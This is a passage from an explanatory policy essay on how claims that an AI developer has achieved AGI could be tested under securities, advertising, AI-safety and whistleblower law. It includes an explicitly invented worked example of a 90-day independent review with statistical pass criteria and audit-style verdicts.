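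Investigators in these cases only had to find out whether the software existed and who did the work. That is much easier than deciding whether a system has human-level intelligence, which was not at issue in any of them. The cases are still useful precedents for a reviewer who discovers that people were secretly helping a system.

Private lawsuits are a slow way to get evidence. Investors usually can't demand a company's documents until a judge has accepted their complaint, which must already give specific reasons to think the statement was false. They may therefore need a leak or an inside witness to begin. The SEC can issue subpoenas without first convincing a judge that it has such reasons.

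### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced in a few sentences that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. It cited Rule 135, which limits what a company can say about a planned share sale. Companies have to be careful about promoting themselves before investors can read the prospectus. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company went public, and Google added the text to its prospectus, which made it subject to the same legal liability as the rest. OpenAI has filed too, so its executives have a similar reason to be careful about casual remarks on AGI.

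Buyers who sue over a false statement in a prospectus don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive them, and the company has very few defences. Its directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they investigated properly. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, so many outsiders had a financial reason to check its statements. But banks and their lawyers mostly review documents and interview managers, so they would probably need outside specialists to test a claim that a model was AGI.

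Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If a false statement in the prospectus came to light and the price fell to $50, Anthropic could owe investors up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion. Even people who had paid $111.50 on the first day could claim no more than $33 a share, because the law doesn't count anything paid above the offering price.

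Those people might not have a claim. In 2023 the Supreme Court confirmed that buyers must trace their shares to the registration statement they are suing over. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Anyone who bought in the market may therefore be unable to show whether a share came from the offering or from an employee.

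Anthropic does not appear to claim in its prospectus that it has AGI, but International Business Times reports that the prospectus describes Claude as having "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". This sounds like a factual claim, but checking it would require deciding what counts as adoption and finding comparable figures for email and the smartphone. Anthropic could argue that it is puffery.

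Anthropic's forecasts matter more for AGI. The commentator Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals without this. The 1995 safe harbour doesn't cover forecasts in an IPO prospectus, so Anthropic has to rely on careful wording and warnings. One warning, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, is that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed".

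Anthropic's prospectus also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic has AGI or is close to it, because companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus so that investors can't sue over an omission. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. Zvi even thinks the company played down the danger to sound like a normal business.

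If a company used an outside reviewer's endorsement in its prospectus and named the reviewer, such as METR, as an expert, it would also need the reviewer's written consent. The reviewer could be liable to investors for that part of the document, so a non-profit that takes no payment for its reviews would have good reason to refuse. If a reviewer did agree, readers could take the endorsement more seriously.

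Now that its shares trade on Nasdaq, Anthropic must publish quarterly and annual reports, certified by its chief executive and chief financial officer. It can't give important information to selected investors without also telling the public. It must report certain events, such as major contracts, within four business days. Achieving AGI isn't one of them, but Nasdaq's own rules require listed companies to promptly disclose information likely to affect their share price, which may be the closest thing to a duty to announce AGI. But Nasdaq makes an exception for unusual circumstances, and a company that could keep its system secret and had a legitimate reason to do so might qualify.

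Listing also increases a company's legal risk when its public statements differ from its internal records. In August 2026 Anthropic published a lower estimate of how much AI had sped up its research than METR found in the company's internal figures. If a listed company did this and investors considered the difference important, people who sold their shares before the higher figure became public could argue that the company had misled them, as the shareholders did in *Basic*.

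Executives' promises are harder to enforce. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would develop AI at a safe pace and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If Anthropic later rushed out a model, a shareholder alleging fraud would probably have to show that Amodei didn't mean the promise when he made it. Other shareholders can't hold him to it by voting either, because the founders control 50.1% of the votes.

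### Statements to customers

Advertising law comes closer to requiring proof. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim *before* making it. It can therefore act against a company that has no evidence, even if nobody has shown that the claim is false. How much evidence the company needs depends on what the evidence would cost, how much harm a false claim could do, and what experts in the field consider adequate.

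In 2024 the FTC applied this rule to DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, though it was only 53% accurate in a test on general text. A developer that told customers its model could do most office jobs as well as people would need to have compared the model with human workers in a very wide range of jobs.

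"Welcome to the AGI era" is harder to challenge because it might be puffery. The FTC would first have to show that customers understand it as a factual claim, perhaps by surveying them. If most took it to mean that Astra could do nearly any mental work as well as a person, OpenAI would need evidence for that meaning even if Brockman meant something else.

The penalties are weak, however. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement. Instead, the FTC gets an order against the company, which then risks a fine of just over $50,000 for each later violation. But the FTC can demand written answers from companies without accusing them of anything, as it did in 2025 with seven companies that offered chatbots as companions. It could use the same power to ask OpenAI how Brockman concluded that AGI had arrived, and which test results he had seen.

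It is uncertain whether the FTC would want to do so. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, distrusts the developers' requests for an antitrust exemption. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), he is also one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force whose aims include keeping America ahead in AI.

Rivals can sue over false advertising too. They would have to prove that the claim was false or misleading, but they could demand internal documents once the case was under way. Vagueness is a defence here as well. In 2000 an appeals court ruled that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was too vague on its own for Pizza Hut to win its case. Rivals that had signed a joint announcement would be unlikely to sue over it.

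In the European Union, courts and consumer authorities can require a company to produce evidence for the factual claims in its advertising. A regulator could use this rule to ask for the evidence behind an AGI claim, but the company could again reply that the claim was too vague to need any.

### The AI safety laws

The table compares three AI safety laws with a federal proposal. Thresholds given in operations are the number of calculations used to train a model.

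| Law | Date | Who has the main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
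| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | All developers of such models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |
| US discussion draft of June 2026 | Not law | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained the most powerful models | $1 million per violation per day |

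Under SB 53, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI helping to kill more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A reviewer of an AGI claim could use this to find people who had tested the model. Developers don't have to compare the model with human workers or publish its failed attempts at other tasks.

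SB 53 also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but this prohibition is aimed at companies that make their models sound safer than they are. A company would probably not break the law by exaggerating a model's capabilities, but it might by hiding a known danger, even if its announcement of AGI were true.

Even within its scope, the law may be difficult to enforce. A company can be fined for breaking its own safety plan, but Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what would count as a violation. Many of the twelve plans they examined contain phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". The plans scored between 8% and 34% on their 65 criteria. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for a large developer such as OpenAI, whose reported revenue is $2 billion a month.

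New York requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California unless people are in imminent danger. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits starting in 2028. The audits could produce a lot of evidence about unreleased models, but an auditor who checks whether a company follows its safety plan doesn't have to decide whether any of those models is AGI.

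California has focused on auditors. Two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, deal respectively with registering AI auditors and with independent organisations that would verify developers' safety practices. Crowell & Moring reports that the state adopted new laws in autumn 2026 to create a validation process for auditors. On 18 November, California's expert advisers recommended state safety standards, which would make audits easier to compare but wouldn't set a threshold for deciding whether a system is AGI.

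The European Union has the strongest powers to obtain evidence. Developers must keep technical documents on how they trained and tested their general-purpose models, and hand them over on request. The European Commission can also run its own evaluations of a model and demand access to it, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse these requests or supply misleading information. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $720 million for a company with revenue of $24 billion.

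The Commission can also put a model under the stricter rules because of its abilities, even if it falls below the threshold for computing power. The criteria include how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones and how autonomous it is. These criteria are the closest thing in the AI Act to a test for AGI. But the Commission would be judging systemic risk, and a model could qualify long before it matched people at most work. The Commission must protect trade secrets, so the public might not see the evidence.

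The AI Act and a California law, AB 2013, require developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary could show whether a company had used a particular website, but it is too general to settle whether the data included the questions from a benchmark.

### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

Under the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, companies promised four layers of checks. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists them as internal controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Brockman signed for OpenAI less than four weeks after welcoming reporters to the AGI era. The auditor will examine the safety controls, so the accord doesn't require OpenAI to support his statement about AGI.

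The accord isn't a law and has no common auditor or testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December the companies must form their internal teams, hire an auditor and announce how they will implement the controls. They promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, which is a weaker commitment.

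The accord could still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that voluntary commitments can influence what later counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. The FTC has also treated broken public promises, particularly about privacy, as deception. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord but never hired an auditor could therefore face a deception case.

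The most important federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would require independent audits, incident reports and model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. Under the discussion draft published in June, auditors would inspect the largest developers every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft would also have replaced some state laws on AI development.

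The bill had not passed by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was rewriting it and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only weaker state laws, and would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will expire, and someone will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

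Trahan's addition would be the most useful part for checking claims about advanced AI. It could require companies to give auditors the kind of evidence that METR got from Anthropic by agreement, such as how much of their research is now done by AI. An AI that can do most AI research isn't necessarily AGI, since it may be bad at other work, but its abilities would be relevant under almost any definition of AGI.

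### Employees who speak out

An engineer who knows that people secretly helped the system during a demonstration may be the best source of evidence about an AGI claim. Whether the law protects that engineer depends on what is wrong with the claim and whom the engineer tells.

SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. It also requires large developers to let these employees raise such concerns anonymously inside the company. An employee who reports an exaggerated AGI claim would usually not be protected. Since August 2026, EU rules against retaliation have covered people who report violations of the AI Act, but exaggerating a model's intelligence isn't necessarily a violation.

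Employees have more protection if the company misled investors. Listed companies can't legally retaliate against staff who report suspected securities fraud, even if they report it only to a manager. This rule has protected Anthropic's employees since the company went public. Employees of a private company such as OpenAI get their strongest federal protection by reporting to the SEC. If their report leads the SEC to collect more than $1 million, they can receive 10% to 30% of it. Federal law also generally lets employees give trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

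Confidentiality agreements can discourage people from using these rights. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had made staff sign agreements that could penalise them for contacting regulators. OpenAI had already said it would remove terms from its exit agreements that barred former employees from criticising it. The SEC forbids agreements that obstruct reports to it, and in 2023 it fined a privately held energy company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 for making departing employees give up their right to a whistleblower reward. None of these rules clearly protects an engineer who tells a journalist or an outside reviewer that an AGI claim is false.

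### Should a company have to prove it?

The best argument for a new disclosure duty is that companies have a reason to be vague under existing law. Investors, customers and the FTC can try to disprove a claim when a developer publishes a definition, a pass mark and a score, but they have very little to disprove when its president talks about an "AGI era".

Legislators could require a company that claims AGI to file its evidence with a regulator. The filing would include the company's definition, the exact model and harness, the results of every test and any human help. A partial precedent is the US rule that investment advisers may not advertise a material fact unless they reasonably believe they can substantiate it when the SEC asks. This was one of the rules that Global Predictions broke.

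Companies would object that such a filing could reveal trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details should stay confidential, but note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. They propose giving full audit reports to the board and, in some cases, to regulators, and a summary to the public. SB 53 also lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must generally explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

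Security is a more serious problem, because a regulator's files on the most advanced models would attract spies. The law could reduce the danger by excluding model weights and most training details from the filing, but some facts that a reviewer needs could still help a rival.

Opponents could also argue that a legal definition of AGI would soon be out of date. California's legislators seem to have expected this problem with SB 53, which requires a state agency to recommend changes to its main definitions every year from 2027. Politicians can also give technical words new meanings. On the day of the accord, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that, for now, the new term legally covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals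 set by people. That would include a program that recommends films. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a better definition, but as Arnold & Porter notes, only Congress can put one into law.

A law could avoid this problem by making each company state its own definition, even if some chose one that is easy to meet. Such a law would also be easier to defend in court. The US government can often require advertisers to state plain facts about what they sell. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A law that forced developers to adopt an official view of AGI could fail for similar reasons.

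Companies could also easily evade the duty if it applied only to the word "AGI", since Sam Altman already prefers to talk about superintelligence. The duty would have to cover any claim that a system matches people at most kinds of mental work, whatever term the company used. Lawyers would still argue over borderline remarks such as Brockman's.

More troublingly, companies might stop talking about their most capable systems. They don't have to announce AGI now, and a costly filing would give them another reason not to. The rule would work better alongside confidential reports on models that companies use only internally. California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. Officials could ask for the results of a few fixed capability tests in the same reports, so that a company couldn't avoid scrutiny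 by saying nothing in public.

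## A worked example: reviewing a consortium's announcement

Suppose that four AI companies announce that a system they built together "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The case and its results are invented. The companies agree to a 90-day review and pay for it in advance through a fund they don't control. An outside body chooses a lead reviewer, two testing teams, an inspection team and a five-person panel that will vote on the verdict.

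| Days | Decision | Who makes it | Evidence requested | Finding that would stop the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | What the claim means and what result would confirm it | Lead reviewer, after hearing the companies | One definition signed by all four companies | The companies can't agree on a meaning |
| 11–15 | Which system to test | Lead reviewer | A hash of the weights, plus the harness, tools, settings and cost limit | The companies can't supply the system they announced |
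| 16–60 | Whether the system beats people in each occupation | Two testing teams that share no data | The system in a sealed environment, and work by human experts | Questions leak widely, or someone secretly helps the system |
| 16–65 | Whether internal records support the claim | Inspection team | Test logs, computing accounts, samples of training data, interviews | Records are forged, or the companies refuse the logs |
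| 66–75 | Which findings need correcting | Lead reviewer, with an arbitrator for redactions | A separate reply from each company, with documents | An error could change the verdict and there is no time to repeat the test |
| 76–90 | The verdict | Panel, by majority vote | The complete file | Redactions would make the published report misleading |

If the review stops early, the panel publishes the reason and whatever verdict the evidence allows.

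Ninety days is roughly enough for an audit at AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to take months and an AAL-3 audit to take years. An AAL-2 audit can't rule out a well-hidden fraud, and the report should say so on its first page.

### Fixing the claim and the system

The lead reviewer first asks whether "work" includes physical work. The companies reply that they meant work done at a computer, which narrows the claim considerably. Suppose computer-based occupations earn 60% of all wages, and the system outperforms people in 64% of that work, measured by wages, but can't do any other work. It would then outperform people at only about 38% of economically valuable work. The reviewer agrees to review the narrower claim but publishes the change, so that nobody mistakes a verdict on computer work for one on the original announcement.

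The reviewer next chooses the human comparison group. For *GDPval*, its test of work tasks, OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience and an average of 14, many of whom had worked for leading employers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The reviewer adopts the same four-year minimum. Such people are probably better than the typical worker, so a system that lost to them might still outperform most people in the job.

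The reviewer also needs a rule for ties when judging whether a system "outperforms" people. In the 2025 GDPval results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Counting ties as successes this way is too generous for a claim to outperform, so the reviewer counts a tie as half a win.

Finally, the reviewer publishes the pass mark. Each testing team will get 30 new tasks in each of 44 occupations, and the system must win more than half the tasks in an occupation to win that occupation. The reviewer will combine the teams' results and confirm this part of the claim only if the 95% confidence interval is entirely above one half.

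On day 11 the companies hand over the system. Because all four run it on their own servers, matching the hash of one copy isn't enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical "signatures" to check that an audited model is the one customers get. The reviewer could send the same few thousand prompts to all four companies' versions and compare the spread of answers. If one company has added a search tool or a stronger safety filter, it is running a different system, and the verdict won't apply to that version.

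The testing teams also need protection from the companies. They adopt ARC Prize's rule that staff must disclose any shares in a laboratory and any advisory role or past or pending job there, and that anyone with such an interest takes no part in decisions about its models. The teams also work in an environment that the companies can't observe. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has offered blind testing in such an environment since July 2026. But NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists only image analysis among its first tasks, so the teams have to build their own environment for office work.

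### Calculating the result

The first team finds that the system beats the experts in 30 of its 44 occupations, or 68%. To estimate the share it would win among all computer-based occupations, the reviewer uses the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of occupations won, n is the number sampled, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.682 and n = 44, the formula gives 0.667 ± 0.133, or about 53% to 80%, which excludes 50%.

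A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is less reliable for small samples and for proportions near 0% or 100%. If the system won all 44 occupations, it would give an interval of 100% to 100%, implying no uncertainty. The Wilson interval would run from 92% to 100%.

The second team finds that the system wins 26 of 44 occupations, or 59%. The interval is now about 44% to 72%, which includes 50%, so this result alone would not confirm the claim.

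A gap of four or more occupations would occur by chance more than a third of the time, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other. Together the teams have 56 wins out of 88, or 64%, with an interval of 53% to 73%, so the combined result passes.

| Occupations won, out of 88 | Position of the interval | Meaning for the tested claim |
|---|---|---|
| 54 or more | Entirely above one half | Supports it |
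| 35 to 53 | Includes one half | Doesn't settle it |
| 34 or fewer | Entirely below one half | Counts against it |

The reviewer could instead have required each team to reach 29 wins, the lowest number out of 44 that excludes one half, but that would often reject a good system. If the true share were 68%, each team would have about a 68% chance of reaching 29, so both would do so less than half the time. The combined test would pass the same system about 93% of the time.

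Two teams are still worthwhile, because one team's leaked questions or faulty software won't affect the other. The reviewer registers a second rule to catch such errors. If the teams' results differ by ten or more occupations, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time, the teams must find out why before anyone combines the results.

### When the interval misleads

The Wilson interval accounts for chance in which occupations the reviewer drew, but not for bias in the list they were drawn from. To choose the 44 occupations in OpenAI's GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took the sectors that each produced more than 5% of US output and selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. This is a sensible way to cover a lot of valuable work, but because the selection wasn't random, the results can't be projected onto the occupations left out. Suppose the chosen occupations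 earned a quarter of all wages and the system won 68% of that work, but only 40% of the rest. Its true share would be 47%, yet the interval calculated from the chosen occupations would lie entirely above 50%.

The reviewer draws the 88 occupations at random, with chances proportional to their total wages, and divides them randomly between the teams. An occupation that pays $20 billion a year in total is ten times as likely to come up on each draw as one that pays $2 billion. A very large occupation might come up twice, and would then count twice. The share of occupations won then estimates the share of wages, which is closer to "economically valuable work" than a count of job titles.

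Running the same tasks more often would tell the teams more about how the system does in their 88 occupations but little about other occupations, so it cannot replace a larger sample. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate needs a wider interval, because the benchmark contains only some of the possible questions. For that interval to exclude one half with a result of 59%, the teams would need about 120 occupations.

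The graders are a more serious problem. Patwardhan and colleagues found that human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and the experts made independent mistakes, each expert would be right about 82% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be right about 92% of the time. The teams therefore use three graders per task. OpenAI's automated grader is much cheaper and agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but a review of AI companies shouldn't depend on a model that one of them might have built.

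Using three graders doesn't correct for a preference they share, and a preference of five percentage points could explain the entire result. Suppose the system's work is exactly as good as the experts' in every occupation. With 30 tasks in each and no ties, it would win about 43% of the occupations by luck. If the graders chose its work 55% of the time because they liked its layout, it would win about 64% of them, or about 57 out of 88, which is slightly more than in this example.

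A shift of that size is realistic, since Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its work and formatting. They also warn that graders might have recognised some models, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally named itself.

The teams can measure this preference by mixing in pairs where people produced both pieces of work and one is laid out in the system's style. They could also require 20 wins out of 30 instead of 16. An equally good system with a five-point advantage from its layout would then win only about 12 of the 88 occupations. But a system whose work was really better 60% of the time would win fewer than a third of them, so the stricter rule would hide real superiority. Measuring the preference seems better. In this example, the teams find no preference large enough to matter.

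Short tasks are also easier than whole jobs. GDPval's tasks take an expert seven hours on average, but they come with full instructions, and a model did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave it less context. Each team therefore also places the system with four employers for six weeks, where it has to ask questions, remember instructions and deal with its own mistakes. It matches or beats an experienced employee in three of the eight jobs. The 95% Wilson interval for that result is 14% to 69%, so the placements are very weak evidence about whether the system could do the same in most jobs.

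### Records, replies and dissents

While the teams run their tests, the inspectors read the companies' records. They choose log files at random instead of accepting a selection, and check the computing accounts for unexplained gaps. They find no secret human help. But they discover that the experts who wrote the tasks for four occupations, all of which the system won, had reused documents from old jobs, and that near-copies of those documents were in the training data.

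The lead reviewer had registered a rule to leave out the affected occupations if a leak was small. That leaves 52 wins out of 84, or 62%, with an interval of 51% to 72%. The result still narrowly passes.

The reviewer sends each company the findings of fact, but not the draft verdict, which could move share prices. The companies reply separately, without seeing one another's replies. Three correct small errors. The fourth also reveals that its own tests had found the system unreliable in legal work, a disagreement the companies had concealed in their joint announcement. Brundage and colleagues recommend documenting companies' replies and, where appropriate, including them in the final record, so that readers can see each objection and the auditor's answer.

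The panel votes four to one that the system passed the test on tasks. The dissenter argues that the four leaked occupations should count as losses, since the companies are responsible for what is in their training data. The system would then have 52 wins out of 88, with an interval of 49% to 69%, which no longer excludes 50%. The majority has the better argument, because it followed a rule fixed in advance and the task writers had caused the leak. But the panel publishes the dissent in full beside the verdict, because it shows how close the result was.

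### The four verdicts

The panel's four verdicts correspond roughly to the possible outcomes of a financial audit: a clean opinion, a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion, and a disclaimer, in which the auditor gives no opinion. PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), a US auditing standard, describes the last three, as does *ISA 705 Revised*, an international standard.

| Verdict | When the panel gives it | Closest opinion in accounting |
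|---|---|---|
| Confirmed for the stated definition | Tests of both tasks and whole jobs pass, and nothing in the records undermines them | Unqualified |
| Partly confirmed | The evidence supports a part of the claim that the panel can describe exactly | Qualified |
| Not shown | The results are inconclusive, or the panel had too little access | Disclaimer |
| Contradicted | A fair and sufficiently large test puts the whole interval below one half, or the records prove the claim false | Adverse |

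The panel's verdict is "partly confirmed". The system outperformed experienced professionals on self-contained tasks in most computer-based work (measured by wages), but the panel could not determine whether it can do most of the jobs.

The PCAOB tells auditors to introduce an exception with "except for" and rejects "subject to" as too weak. The exception must also describe the possible effect on the accounts, not just the auditor's lack of access. Under a similar rule, the panel would have to write "except that people may have corrected the system's answers in up to 12 occupations", not just "except for limits on our access to server logs". Readers could then understand the exception without knowing what a server log is.

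The companies could have refused some requests without lowering the verdict. If they had withheld their training data, the panel could still have relied on newly written questions, though it would have missed the four leaks. If they had run the system on their own servers and withheld the server logs, the panel could not have ruled out human help, so it could not have given a favourable verdict. If they had withheld the system itself, the only possible verdict would have been "not shown", unless other records proved the claim false. A verdict of "contradicted" generally requires less access than "confirmed", because a fair test that the system clearly fails is enough.

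Redaction is different because the panel has seen evidence that readers can't. The verdict can stand if it doesn't depend on the redacted passages. Otherwise, the panel should give at most "partly confirmed", and should confirm only what the published evidence supports. If that evidence supports nothing definite, the verdict should be "not shown".

When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw "adverse inferences", citing the PCAOB standard as a precedent. But under that standard, an auditor whose client significantly restricts the audit should ordinarily give no opinion, which is milder than finding the accounts false. The milder rule is fairer, since a company may have an honest reason for secrecy that it can't explain. But it also lets a company with a false claim avoid a verdict of "contradicted" by refusing access.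 The panel can reduce that advantage by naming the company and listing what it refused. In a consortium, the other three companies would then have a reason to put pressure on the fourth.

When auditors give no opinion on the accounts as a whole, the PCAOB also forbids them from approving individual items, because readers might overlook the disclaimer. Similarly, if the verdict of an AGI review were "not shown", the companies could still advertise that their system had "beaten experts in 30 occupations". Hiding the results would be worse, since researchers need them. The panel could publish them in an appendix and, as a condition of the review, require the companies to quote the verdict whenever they quote a score.

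### Speed and secrecy

The amount of work justifies taking 90 days. The two teams need human experts to complete 2,640 tasks, which takes about 18,500 hours at GDPval's average of seven hours each. Three graders who each spend an hour on every task add 7,900 hours. To finish in 45 days, the teams would need about 100 professionals working full-time. At $100 an hour, their pay would come to $2.6 million, compared with the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate for a whole AAL-2 audit.

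The panel could test ten occupations in three weeks, but the system would have to win nine of them before the panel could rule out a true win rate of one half. A year-long review would produce much better evidence about whole jobs, but the companies might have replaced the system by then. The best compromise is probably to publish a dated verdict on day 90 and continue the job placements. If the panel later changes its verdict, it should follow the PCAOB's rule for revised opinions and state the earlier verdict, its date and why it changed.

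The conflict between secrecy and public checking is easier to resolve here than in METR's assessment of Anthropic, because most of the important evidence doesn't belong to the companies. The testing teams wrote the questions, hired the experts and collected the grades. They can publish one team's questions and answers in full and keep the other team's hidden for testing the next system. Outsiders could then regrade half of the review. The companies should be able to redact only their internal records.

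### Before the verdict

Governments and investors have to make some decisions before 90 days have passed, but they don't need the same level of proof. Suppose that on the day of the announcement both give the claim a 15% chance of being true. Suppose also that a government could spend $50 million on protecting the system's weights and testing it for dangerous abilities, and that this would prevent $2 billion in damage to the country if the claim is true. The measures would prevent an expected $300 million in damage, so they are worth the money, as they would be at any probability above 2.5%.

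Now suppose a share in one of the companies is worth $150 if the claim is true and $100 if it is false. At a probability of 15%, the share is worth $107.50. An investor who pays $130 is behaving as if the probability were 60%. The same weak evidence can therefore justify a government in taking precautions and an investor in refusing to pay much more for the shares. The figures are invented, but each decision depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as the probability.

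A government should start with steps it can reverse. It can demand confidential safety results, check the companies' security, and delay buying the system for hospitals or the military. It should not grant an antitrust exemption or a large subsidy because of the announcement, since both would be hard to withdraw if the verdict were "contradicted". Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of government purchases, especially in health and defence, but acknowledge that some developers don't sell to governments.

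They also expect investors, insurers and customers to press companies for audits before any law requires them. An investor who has promised money on the achievement of AGI could hold it in escrow until there is a favourable verdict. Insurers could state whether their policies cover damage caused by the system, so that businesses know who would pay. An employer can try the system on its own work, and may learn more about its own needs that way than from the panel's verdict. It should keep the staff who know how to correct the system's mistakes.

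The safety measures shouldn't end automatically if the verdict is "not shown" or even "contradicted". A system that does worse than accountants and lawyers at most of their work could still be very good at breaking into computers, and the panel did not test for that.
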